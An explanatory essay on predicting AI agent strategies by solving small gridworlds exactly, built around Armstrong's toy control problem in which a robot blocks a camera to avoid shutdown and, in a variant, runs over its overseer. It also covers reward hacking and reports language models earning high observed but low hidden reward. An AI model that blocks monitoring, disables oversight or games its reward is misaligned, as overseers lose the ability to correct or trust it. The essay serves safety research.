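# Anticipating the Strategies of Stronger AI Agents by Solving Small Environments Exactly

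## Solving a small environment, and what is inferred from it

AI safety researchers can study how an AI agent might misbehave without training one. They define a very small world, such as a grid of squares with a robot, some boxes and a camera, and have a computer go through every situation that can arise in it to find the course of action that earns the most reward. If that course begins with blocking the camera, the researchers know this before any robot has done it. They limit how far ahead the computer looks, how much it searches or what information it is given to try to approximate agents of different strength, and so list strategies that stronger systems may adopt later. Stuart Armstrong described an early case in 2015, in *A toy model of the control problem*, where a robot blocks a camera so that it can push extra boxes into a hole. Several people have since programmed it.

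### States, actions and values

The method uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and collecting rewards. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, meaning everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a single number), and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows that policy. An environment of this kind is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

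Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats that proviso as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state has to include everything from the past that still makes a difference. If a robot threw a cloth over a sensor ten steps ago and the cloth is still there, the state has to include the cloth.

Many MDPs also have a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The same chapter has a five-by-five grid that shows how strongly value depends on policy. One square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to another part of the grid, bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The square's value is only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, less than the immediate reward of 10, because the agent will probably hit the edge soon afterwards. The value rises to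 24.4 for an agent that always makes the best move, since it can walk back and collect the 10 repeatedly.

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in expected total reward, whatever the starting state. Every finite MDP has at least one. Where there are several, they all give each state the same value, V*, and these values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

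Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. Each available action has a total, which is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states it could lead to. The value of s is the largest of these totals. Each state has one such equation, so a world with n states gives n equations in n unknowns.

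The equation is circular, since it defines values in terms of other values. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to dynamic programming, the principle of solving a problem by combining the solutions of its subproblems. The textbook's next chapter, *Dynamic Programming*, explains that *value iteration* does this by turning the Bellman equation into an update rule. The method starts with a guessed value for every state, say 0, computes the right-hand side of the equation from these guesses, and uses the results as the new guesses. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep, and with enough sweeps the guesses converge to V*. Reaching V* exactly can take infinitely many sweeps, so in practice the program stops once a sweep changes the values by less than some small threshold. Finding the policy then takes little extra computation, since it only requires choosing an action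 that gives the largest sum in each state.

If the first guess is 0 for every state, then after k sweeps the number attached to a state is the most reward an agent can collect in k steps from that state. Stopping after k sweeps therefore gives the best behaviour for a *planning horizon* of k steps, ignoring any later reward.

### A sensor and three steps

A robot has two boxes to deliver and receives a reward of +1 for each delivery. A sensor at the drop-off point ends the episode (one run of the task) as soon as it detects a delivery. The robot can cover the sensor, which reduces its total reward by 0.1, and the episode then lasts until it has delivered both boxes. Future rewards are not discounted.

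| Planning horizon | Deliver at once | Cover the sensor first | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −0.1 | Deliver |
| 2 steps | 1 | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | Deliver |
| 3 steps | 1 | −0.1 + 1 + 1 = 1.9 | Cover |

Value iteration computes these numbers backward from the end of the task. The first sweep gives a value of 1 to every state in which the robot still has a box to deliver. In the second, the state "sensor covered, two boxes left" rises to 2, because a delivery there earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. The starting state's update still uses the old value of 1, so covering the sensor is worth 0.9. The third sweep uses the new value of 2, which raises the value of covering to 1.9. A fourth sweep changes nothing, so the values are exact and a longer horizon would not change the plan.

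Nothing in the program represents deceit or escaping oversight. Covering the sensor slightly reduces the immediate reward, and the gain comes two steps later, so a solver that adds up only two steps of reward leaves out the second delivery. A low discount factor γ has a similar effect. The covering plan has value −0.1 + γ + γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is above about 0.66.

### Observed and intended reward

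By its own score, the robot does better at horizon 3 than at horizon 2. Its designers would disagree, because they wanted one box delivered under a working sensor. Suppose they would give that outcome 1 and the covering plan 0. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives, from *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. Planning one more step raises the robot's observed reward from 1 to 1.9 and lowers its intended reward from 1 to 0.

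*Reward hacking* is earning high observed reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) attribute it to a mismatch between what designers intend and what their reward function specifies. They also describe multi-step reward hacking, in which the payoff requires at least two steps together. The sensor plan is an example, because covering the sensor without delivering earns nothing, and delivering without covering it ends the episode with a reward of 1.

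Everyday mistakes in a reward function are enough to create such a gap. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a boat race in which the observed and true rewards agree on most courses, except for a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grids, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what its designers want. In one grid, the way to the goal leads through a square that halts the agent half the time. A button off to the side disables the halting mechanism, and an agent gets the highest observed reward by making the detour to press it.

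*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it is to write a simpler reward that is incomplete but harmless. It defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising the proxy's expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Each expected total is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines one direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises the proxy total and lowers the true one. If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant.

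Language models also show a gap between observed and hidden reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 grids into text. In one grid, taking a shortcut reduces reward only when a supervisor is present, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward but 13.39 in hidden reward. Some failures of this kind probably come from confusion, because the prompts left out the goal. When the experimenters told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the maximum of about 45.

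### What "exactly" means, and why one solution is not a list

An exact solution is exact only for the model as written. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists three requirements for solving one: accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and states that carry all the relevant history. Backgammon fails the second requirement because it has about 10²⁰ states, and the textbook estimates that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years. A small environment meets all three because its author designed it that way, but the solver can choose only among the actions the author listed. The robot above cannot unplug the sensor or slip two boxes past it as one, because those actions are not on the list, and 1.9 is the best total without them.

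Ties cause a different problem. Suppose the penalty for covering the sensor is 1 instead of 0.1. At horizon 3 both plans now total 1, so both are optimal, and which one the program prints may depend on the order in which it lists the actions. A researcher who runs it once and gets the honest delivery could wrongly conclude that covering never scores as well. Ties are common enough to appear in textbook exercises. In *Dynamic Programming*, a gambler trying to reach 100 dollars bets on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and value iteration finds one of many equally good policies. The remedy is to keep all the actions that reach the maximum in each state. Any policy built only from those actions is optimal.

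Papers differ in what they infer from the set of optimal policies. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) studies a principal who pays an agent to reach a target. It makes the worst-case assumption that the agent follows an optimal policy that can miss the target if one exists, and otherwise follows the optimal policy that costs the principal most. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to respond to a fact only if every optimal policy responds to it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues ask which states are useful for many goals, and they count an action as optimal when at least one optimal policy takes it.

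The "at least one" rule is better for listing strategies to worry about, because the strict rule would drop covering the sensor whenever an honest plan did equally well. But the list can still miss strategies that are nearly optimal. At a cost of 1.01, for example, the covering plan earns 0.99 and is left off because it falls 0.01 short of the best plan. The solver also computes this gap, which is worth reporting.

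### From a solved environment to a forecast

So far all of this is arithmetic about a made-up world. Turning it into a forecast about AI systems takes an argument with three premises:

(A) A solver under a given *capability setting*, meaning a limit on its horizon, search, knowledge or actions, represents an agent of that capability.

(B) Training produces agents that do what is optimal at that capability.

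(C) The small environment keeps the options and incentives of the real one.

If all three hold, and the solver covers the sensor at some setting, then a trained agent of matching strength will do something similar in the real setting. Researchers can also infer from a strategy's absence that agents of that strength will not use it. This inference needs more care, because ties and unlisted actions can hide a strategy.

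Premise A allows horizon 2 in the sensor example to stand for a weaker agent and horizon 3 for a stronger one. Armstrong uses the number of backward passes in the same way in *Toy model of the AI control problem*. The solver can also be limited in other ways. Gwern Branwen's *AI Risk Demos* proposes using the quality of the agent's model of its environment to represent intelligence, and the amount of search to represent computing resources. Without any limits, the solver returns a fully optimal policy, which Turner and colleagues consider a reasonable way to formalize a "highly intelligent" agent.

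Premise B is about learning. For the robot, the premise is that training an agent able to plan three steps ahead will end with the sensor covered. Everitt and colleagues rely on a similar premise in *Agent Incentives*, because their definitions all concern optimal policies but they want to use them to predict how trained systems behave. Farquhar and colleagues give a reason to expect learned policies to match optimal ones: reinforcement learning approximately solves the same dynamic programming problem that value iteration solves exactly. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left the extension to learned ones for future work.

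Premise C is the claim that what the grid leaves out of the real world would not change which strategies earn the most reward. For the robot's behavior to tell us anything about a real warehouse, the warehouse must have some check that a machine can easily disable and gain from disabling, and nothing else there, such as a foreman who notices the cloth, may remove that gain. Leike and colleagues make a modest version of the claim when they describe their grids as minimal safety checks. They argue that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, but not that an algorithm that behaves well on a grid is safe elsewhere. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues list what we assume when we model any part of the world as an MDP, namely separate time steps, a definite state and action at each, a free choice of action,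 and rules that stay the same over time. They think these assumptions roughly fit the universe as we understand it, if necessary by letting the state be the state of the whole universe. Premise C goes further, because a grid with a robot and two boxes leaves out most of that state.

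## Planning depth as a measure of capability

Armstrong's 2015 problem is set on a grid with six boxes and a hole in the bottom right corner. A robot can push boxes but cannot pull them. Its designers want it to put one box in the hole and then stop. As a precaution, they place a camera in the bottom left corner, looking along the bottom row. A simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a box in the hole, but a box left in the bottom row blocks the camera's view of the hole.

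The robot gets a reward of 1 if at least one box is in the hole when the task ends, and it can never get more than 1. The environment is noisy, so each box in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of producing the reward. With n independent boxes, the robot misses the reward with probability 0.01ⁿ, so each extra box still raises its expected reward slightly.

| Boxes in the hole | Chance of the reward | Added by the last box |
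|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.000099 |
| 6 | 1 − 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each move also reduces the robot's reward by a small amount, ε. The five extra boxes together add just under 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the robot's total reward only if the penalties for the extra moves total less than about 0.01.

The exact layout of the grid appears in *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a write-up on Gwern Branwen's website of an early attempt to program the problem. R is the robot, B a box and H the hole:

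```
. . . . . . R
. . . B . . B
. B . . B . .
. . B . . B .
. . . . . . H
```

In this layout, the honest plan takes three moves down, which push the box beneath the robot into the hole. To get two boxes in, the robot first goes down twice, leaving that box just above the hole. It then goes left and down, pushing another box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view. Going up, right and down pushes the first box into the hole unseen, and going left, left, down and right pushes the blocking box in after it. This plan takes eleven moves, eight more than the honest plan, so the second box is worth fetching only if ε is below 0.0099/8, or about 0.0012. A third box is at least four pushes from the hole and adds 0.000099, so ε would have to be below about 0.000025. Armstrong's robot goes for all six boxes because he assumed that the penalty per move was close to zero.

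The plan also works with a robot that has little autonomy. Armstrong describes a version in which the planning program only chooses which box a very simple robot pushes next. The program picks a box whose path crosses the camera's view, then switches to another box when the first one is blocking the camera.

### The same problem solved at increasing depth

In October 2017 Armstrong published an exact solution of a simplified version, in *Toy model of the AI control problem*. This version has few enough states for a program to store a *Q-value* for every action in every state, meaning the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The program fills in the table by value iteration. Each sweep is a *full backup*, and Armstrong treats the number of backups as the depth of the robot's foresight. He lists these depths:

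| Depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself efficiently, to avoid losing too much reward |
| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, after which the camera's program switches it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes two boxes in |
| 18 | Carries out the depth-17 plan efficiently |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes all the boxes in, with no wasted moves |
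| 32 | Same plan, and its Q-values are now correct |
| 45 | Every Q-value is correct, so the robot follows the best plan from any starting position |

At depth 0 the table contains no information and all actions tie. At depth 3 each move carries a penalty and the robot cannot foresee any reward, so its best choice is to crash, which ends the run and stops the losses, even though it looks like a malfunction.

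The robot follows the best plan from depth 20 but doesn't have the right values for it until depth 32, probably because the plan is longer than 20 steps and the robot looks ahead again at every move. It uses the same table throughout, so after ten moves it still looks 20 steps ahead rather than ten. Farquhar and colleagues set up their solver in the same way. A robot of depth 20 can therefore complete a longer plan, as long as the plan's next move always looks best over the next 20 steps.

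A task that really ends after 20 steps is different, because the agent has 19 steps left after its first move, then 18, and so on. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* that each of these horizons has its own best policy, and the best action may differ from one horizon to the next.

In this grid, more backups after depth 45 change nothing. Because the grid is solved exactly, Armstrong can rule out surprises at any greater depth, which no amount of testing could do for a trained system.

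### Why depth 16 gives no warning of depth 17

The robot does what its designers want at every depth from 6 to 16. An engineer who tested it at all eleven depths would see it succeed each time and might reasonably expect it to succeed at depth 17 too. The robot would not have partly blocked the camera or tried moving a box towards the bottom row.

As with covering the sensor, the plan loses reward at first and gains it later, when the second box drops. Suppose the extra moves lose c in total and the gain, g, arrives at step n. A solver with a horizon shorter than n counts the loss but not the gain, so it ranks the plan below honest delivery. With a horizon of n or more, it counts both and ranks the plan higher if g is greater than c. As the horizon grows, the solver's behaviour stays the same until the ranking flips and then changes all at once, because it always takes the action with the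 highest total.

The size of the gain therefore does not affect where the threshold lies. If the second box carried a reward of a million, a robot that could not foresee it would still ignore it. If the penalty for the extra moves exceeds the box's reward, the robot stays honest at every depth. The number of steps before the gain arrives sets the threshold, and that number depends on the layout of the grid and the rules for pushing boxes. Farquhar and colleagues raised the threshold in a similar grid by requiring more boxes to block the camera.

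The sensor example from the previous section suggests that the engineer can get some warning from the Q-values even when the robot's behaviour gives none, but only up to a point. At horizon 1, covering the sensor scored 1.1 less than delivering at once. At horizon 2 it scored only 0.1 less, a margin narrow enough to deserve attention. However, a robot with only one box to deliver has the same totals at horizon 2, 1 for delivering and 0.9 for covering first, and it will not cover the sensor at any horizon. The engineer cannot tell the harmless environment from the dangerous one with a two-step calculation, because they differ only at the third step.

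A robot that behaves well at depth 16 and badly at depth 17 resembles what AI safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* uses the term for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. The usual worry is that the weak system already has a reason to wait, but the depth-16 robot has no such reason. According to its table, blocking the camera wastes moves, and it would make the same choice if nobody were watching. An observer can tell these cases apart by reading the table, but not from behaviour alone.

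### More foresight does not always earn more reward

If planning depth is to stand for capability, a deeper solver should do better than a shallower one, at least by its own score. It usually does, but Farquhar and colleagues give a small counterexample in an appendix. An agent chooses once between up and down, then collects three rewards in a row. Going up brings 1, −10 and 100, while going down brings −1, 10 and −100.

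| Horizon | Up, as the solver sees it | Down, as the solver sees it | Choice | Total actually earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | Up | 91 |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | Down | −91 |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | Up | 91 |

The one-step agent chooses the better path by luck, since that path also has the better first reward. The two-step agent also counts the second reward, which makes the worse path look better. An agent that looks ahead to the end of the task always does at least as well as any other, so a longer horizon can do worse than a shorter one only if it stops before the end. The two-step agent's mistake doesn't come from a badly specified reward, because 91 and −91 are both totals of the reward it is trying to maximise.

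A short-sighted agent can also stumble into a long reward hack by chance. Suppose the robot in the sensor example also earned 1.2 for putting away a cloth, and the only place for the cloth was over the sensor. Covering the sensor would then bring 1.1 at once, after the 0.1 penalty, compared with 1 for a delivery. A robot with a one-step horizon would therefore cover the sensor and then deliver both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a limited horizon cannot rule this out, but they consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks an agent is optimised to find, because a long plan that looks good but is actually bad is hard to find by chance. That argument is convincing for a plan that needs many unusual moves, but less so when the robot has an ordinary reason to make the first move.

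Since the 1980s, researchers on game-playing programs have known of a related effect called *lookahead pathology*, in which a program searches more deeply and chooses worse moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews the history. The effect first appeared in artificial two-player games. Later work found it most pronounced where each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the program's estimate of a position can take only a few values. A solver that starts with 0 in every state is an extreme case of the last condition, because it treats everything beyond its horizon as worth the same.

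The effect is uncommon in real games. It occurs in some parts of chess, but deeper search was still a key reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that the effect can occur in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that adds one position at a time to its search, even if the program evaluates each position perfectly. Their theorem requires a very large value for the setting that makes the program try neglected moves, at least about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions. At that level, how well a move has done has almost no influence on whether the program tries it again. Their experiments, which matter more in practice, showed the effect under a wide range of conditions, but again in artificial games.

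The disorder ends with enough depth, at least if the agent discounts future rewards. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof of the classical *turnpike theorem*. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is a number K such that, after K or more backups, the solver picks only actions that are optimal over an infinite horizon.

The proof uses the fact that, with finitely many actions, there is a smallest amount Δ by which a non-optimal action falls short of the best one. Each backup brings the estimated values closer to the true ones. Once every estimate is within Δ/2 of the true value, errors can no longer make a non-optimal action look better than an optimal one.

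The required depth follows from a bound that De Asis and colleagues state for a fixed policy and that also holds for optimal values. The error after h steps is at most γʰ·R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward in absolute size. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this bound falls below Δ/2 = 0.05 after 51 steps, so a solver of depth 51 or more cannot pick a wrong first action.

Without discounting, the theorem needs further conditions. For example, if every reward is positive, the values grow without limit. The values in Armstrong's table did settle, after 45 backups.

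### A hard horizon and a discount factor

Researchers often represent foresight with a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps, and treat a low γ as a short horizon. Both methods make distant rewards count for less. An agent with a fixed horizon of k steps gives full weight to the next k rewards and none to later ones, whereas discounting multiplies the weight by γ at each step, so it never reaches zero.

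To compare them, take the grid above and change the reward so that every box in the hole pays 1 for certain. The honest plan delivers one box on the third move, and the robot is then switched off for good. The blocking plan delivers boxes on the seventh and eleventh moves. Under a hard horizon, with a tiny cost per move to break ties, the robot blocks the camera from horizon 11 onwards. Under discounting, the honest plan is worth γ² and the blocking plan γ⁶ + γ¹⁰, so the robot blocks the camera when

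$$\gamma^4 + \gamma^8 > 1,$$

which holds when γ is above about 0.887.

If the reward in the second box rises to 10, the hard threshold stays at 11, because a shorter horizon excludes that box whatever its reward. The threshold for γ falls from 0.887 to about 0.721, since a large enough reward still counts after heavy discounting. A common rule of thumb converts γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which for 0.721 is less than four. A robot whose horizon is under four steps by this rule would still carry out an eleven-step plan. Ensuring that an agent ignores distant rewards therefore requires a hard horizon, and Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about training.

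The conversion from discount factor to planning depth also depends partly on convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.9, this gives 29 steps if we leave out 5% of the weight and 44 if we leave out 1%, while the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) gives 10.

What happens after the robot is switched off can matter even more than the horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that end in a certain state from tasks that continue indefinitely, where the agent maximises its average reward. Armstrong's problem ends when the robot is switched off. In the version described in *DQN agent in toy control problem*, the board resets and the robot begins again. If the robot keeps collecting rewards after each restart, the honest plan earns more,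 because it delivers one box every three moves while the blocking plan delivers two every eleven. The robot then has no reason to block the camera, however far ahead it looks.

This may explain a comment on *Toy model of the AI control problem*. A reader who had experimented with the earlier demo reported that the best strategy under its rules was to do exactly what the humans wanted. Blocking the camera helps the robot only if being switched off leaves it worse off.

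### What a depth of 17 could mean in a trained system

A researcher sets a solver's planning depth directly. A trained neural network has no such setting, but several quantities could take its place.

The most direct counterpart is the number of steps over which training gives an action credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues limit this number in their training method. In their grid experiments, they do this by stopping value iteration after a set number of updates. Setting the limit to 17 would restrict what training reinforces, but the resulting agent could still act on longer plans. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time yet write coherent paragraphs.

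The discount factor γ used in training is an even weaker guide. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson et al., 2019) notes that engineers often discount rewards because the undiscounted total is hard to learn, even when that total is what they care about. γ then partly reflects the difficulty of learning.

The threshold also depends on the size of a step. In Armstrong's grid, a step is one move to a neighbouring square. Splitting every move into two half-moves would raise the threshold from 17 to about 34 without changing the plan or making the robot more capable. For a language model, Farquhar and colleagues suggest one turn of dialogue or one web request as a natural step. But a model can write a whole program in one turn, and that program could contain every move needed to block a camera and empty a warehouse. This plan would have a depth of 1 if measured in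 turns. Thresholds from two environments are comparable only if a step covers about the same amount of activity in both.

Some learning agents do not plan. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from experience. It has no model of the grid to look ahead with, so its progress has to be measured in actions taken. It seemed to learn to push a box into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to push a box into the bottom row first by 30,000, though according to the write-up it is hard to tell what the network is doing. *AI Risk Demos* estimates that learning the full camera-blocking strategy takes perhaps 100,000 trials.

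A solver needs one more backup to plan one step further, but a learning agent has to come across the longer plan through trial and error. An agent that picks one of four directions at random will follow a particular eleven-move sequence about once in 4.2 million attempts, and a particular seventeen-move sequence about once in 17 billion. Real learning is much faster, because many sequences work and the agent builds on partial successes, but longer plans are still harder to find.

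The size of the gain also matters a great deal for an agent that learns from experience, though it does not affect a solver's threshold. The write-up lowered the chance of reward from 0.99 to 0.8 because 0.99 slowed learning considerably. Under Armstrong's original rule, that change would raise the value of a second box from 0.0099 to 0.16. A solver can act on either figure, but a learning agent has to detect the difference among random successes and failures, and a difference of one in a hundred takes hundreds of runs to detect.

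The number 17 therefore does not correspond to a property of a trained system. The order in which agents find the strategies is more likely to carry over. Pushing one box into the hole takes less foresight than blocking the camera first, and less luck to discover by trial and error, so both kinds of agent should find it earlier. The order could still differ for a system that starts with knowledge from elsewhere. A language model that has read many stories about burglars covering cameras would already have the idea, and might try it before learning to push boxes efficiently.

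## Search budgets, world models and assumed oracles

Value iteration needs a table entry for every state, and the number of states grows quickly with the size of the world. *DQN agent in toy control problem* gives the number of states in Armstrong's grid as 3³⁵, or 5 × 10¹⁶, because each of the 35 squares can hold a box, the robot or nothing. That figure includes boards with more than one robot. With one robot and at most six boxes, there are about 59 million arrangements, which an ordinary computer can store. But a ten-by-ten grid with twenty boxes has about 5 × 10²⁰ arrangements of the boxes alone, which is far too many to store in a table.

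The alternative is to look only at what can follow from the current state. A *search tree* has the current state at its root, a branch for each available action, and further branches from each resulting state. With four moves per step, a tree 17 steps deep contains 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, sequences of moves. This number doesn't depend on how many states the world has, but it grows much faster with depth than the work of filling in a table. Going from 17 steps to 32 raises the work for a table of 59 million states from about 4 billion updates to about 7.5 billion, while the tree grows from 17 billion sequences to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Much of the tree is repetition, since moving left and then up usually gives the same board as moving up and then left, and a simple tree stores both.

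### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds only part of the tree and searches mostly where early results look good. It repeats four phases until it has used up its search budget. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) calls these phases selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation (or backup).

In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and moves down through the part of the tree it has already built. The best-known rule for choosing a branch comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treat each state as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, one for each action, and choose the action with the highest value of

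$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q(s, a) is the average total reward of earlier runs that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program tried a in s. The second term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets that term's weight. Kocsis and Szepesvári call the resulting algorithm UCT.

When selection reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds a new state (expansion). From there it plays to the end, often with random moves (simulation), and uses the total reward to update the average of every action along the path (backup). Once the budget runs out, it returns the action from the starting state with the highest average.

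The robot with the sensor shows how MCTS differs from value iteration, which takes the maximum over continuations straight away. MCTS averages over the runs it has made, so a good plan with many bad continuations gets a low estimate at first. Suppose the robot has three steps and, once it has covered the sensor, can either deliver a box or stand still at each remaining step. Delivering at once brings 1. Covering the sensor and then continuing at random delivers one box on average, for a total of 0.9, although the best continuation brings 1.9. Suppose that after ten runs the program has tried delivering six times and covering four times. With c = 1, delivering scores 1 + 0.62 = 1.62 and covering scores 0.9 + 0.76 = 1.66, so the program tries covering again. As it learns which moves work after covering, it chooses them more often, and the average climbs towards 1.9.

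Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of runs grows. In their tests on random two-player games, the number of runs needed to find the right move grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible lines of play, about as fast as for alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games. Later programs often don't use random play-outs. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, describes an evaluation phase that estimates the value of a new state instead.

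### What the robot knows and how long it searches

In *AI Risk Demos*, Branwen proposes varying search and knowledge separately by running MCTS on Armstrong's problem with different numbers of simulations and different *world models*. A world model is the program the search uses to work out what each move leads to.

The proposal uses a version of the problem revised by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An overseer, A, stands on the grid, and in *Toy model* the robot can "kill" A by running it over. Sats (2017), in *Visualization of the AI Control Problem*, gives full rules for a grid with three boxes. The robot loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for each box it delivers. A cannot move, wants only one box delivered, and stops the robot after the first. Running A over lets the robot earn another 200 points, so it raises the robot's score if the detour and the two further deliveries take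 fewer than 200 extra moves, as they usually will on Sats's ten-by-ten grid.

Branwen works out the best plan for each world model, adding one piece of knowledge at a time:

| What the robot's model includes | Best plan according to the model |
|---|---|
| Grid and boxes: A is an object the robot can run over, and the first delivery always ends the episode | Deliver one box as fast as possible |
| Control mechanism: the first delivery ends the episode only if A is still there | Run A over, then deliver all the boxes |
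| A's algorithm: A also stops the robot if no box arrives within a time limit | Run A over before the limit, then deliver all the boxes |
| The robot's own algorithm: the robot can spend a move on making itself immune to A | Unsettled: usually as before, with immunity worth buying only if the robot might miss the limit |

The control mechanism makes the most difference. Learning A's algorithm changes little, because the robot loses a point per move and so already has reason to hurry. The time limit is Branwen's guess at what Tallinn had in mind. Without the penalty per move, a robot that didn't know about the limit might take eleven moves to reach A when the limit is ten, and fail every time. Immunity uses up one point and protects up to about 300, so under Sats's rewards it would be worthwhile once the risk of being too late exceeded roughly one in 300.

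A robot with the first model is safe at any search budget, because its model contains no benefit from running A over. A robot with the second model may behave the same way, but only because it has not searched enough to find that benefit. With a hundred times more computing power, only the second robot can choose to run A over. A researcher who reports that a planner behaved well should therefore also report its search budget and world model.

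The settings partly depend on each other. According to a comment under *A toy model of the control problem*, a robot with enough computing power might work out where its environment came from and deduce the camera's behaviour from that. Armstrong also notes that the overseer, A, could protect itself by running the robot's algorithm to predict the robot's actions, but if the robot can run A's algorithm too, each calculation contains the other, and except in special cases neither reaches an answer.

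Branwen suggests that a search of 1,000 iterations might usually find the intended strategy, and a search of 10,000 the harmful one. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. They also aren't directly comparable with the 100,000 or so trials that the learning agent needed to discover camera-blocking, because a planner's iterations take place inside its model and a learner's trials take place in the world. One reader of Armstrong's 2015 post objected that somebody would notice the robot learning to misbehave long before it got all six boxes in. That is a fair point about the learning agent, whose partial successes are all visible. A planner can carry out the whole strategy correctly on its first attempt, and Branwen preferred MCTS mainly because it would show this. However, Branwen's planner starts with an accurate model, since the search can use the gridworld's own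 code. A robot that had to learn how A behaves would need some trials in the world first.

### Why a failed search proves so little

If a search finds a plan that runs over the overseer and collects 300 points, anyone can replay the plan in the same model and check the total. If the total is right, the exploit exists, at least in the model, no matter how the program found it or how good the program is. If the world involves chance, the check takes many replays, because a plan can score well once by luck.

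Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, even after an enormous search. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses an environment called the D-chain, which has two actions at every step. Taking action 1 D times in a row earns the maximum reward of 1. Switching to action 2 ends the run with a smaller reward, which shrinks the longer the agent has followed the correct path. With D = 25, switching immediately earns 0.96, one step later 0.92, and so on down to 0.

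A search that follows average rewards therefore keeps returning to the early exits. For D = 25, Orseau and Munos calculate that one variant of UCT needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ runs to reach the best reward, while trying every sequence takes 2²⁵, or about 34 million. They prove a similar bound for the search rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, assuming that the neural network guiding the search rates both actions equally. Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem still holds, since the search eventually succeeds.

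The D-chain is an artificial worst case, and the bounds do not apply to a program that remembers which endings it has already visited. But the chain resembles the camera-blocking plan, which is also rewarded only at the end. The bound also depends on the search method. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) analyses a different tree search on the same chain, with a bound proportional to 2ᴰ⁺¹, or about 67 million for D = 25. According to the paper, this doesn't make its method better than MCTS in general.

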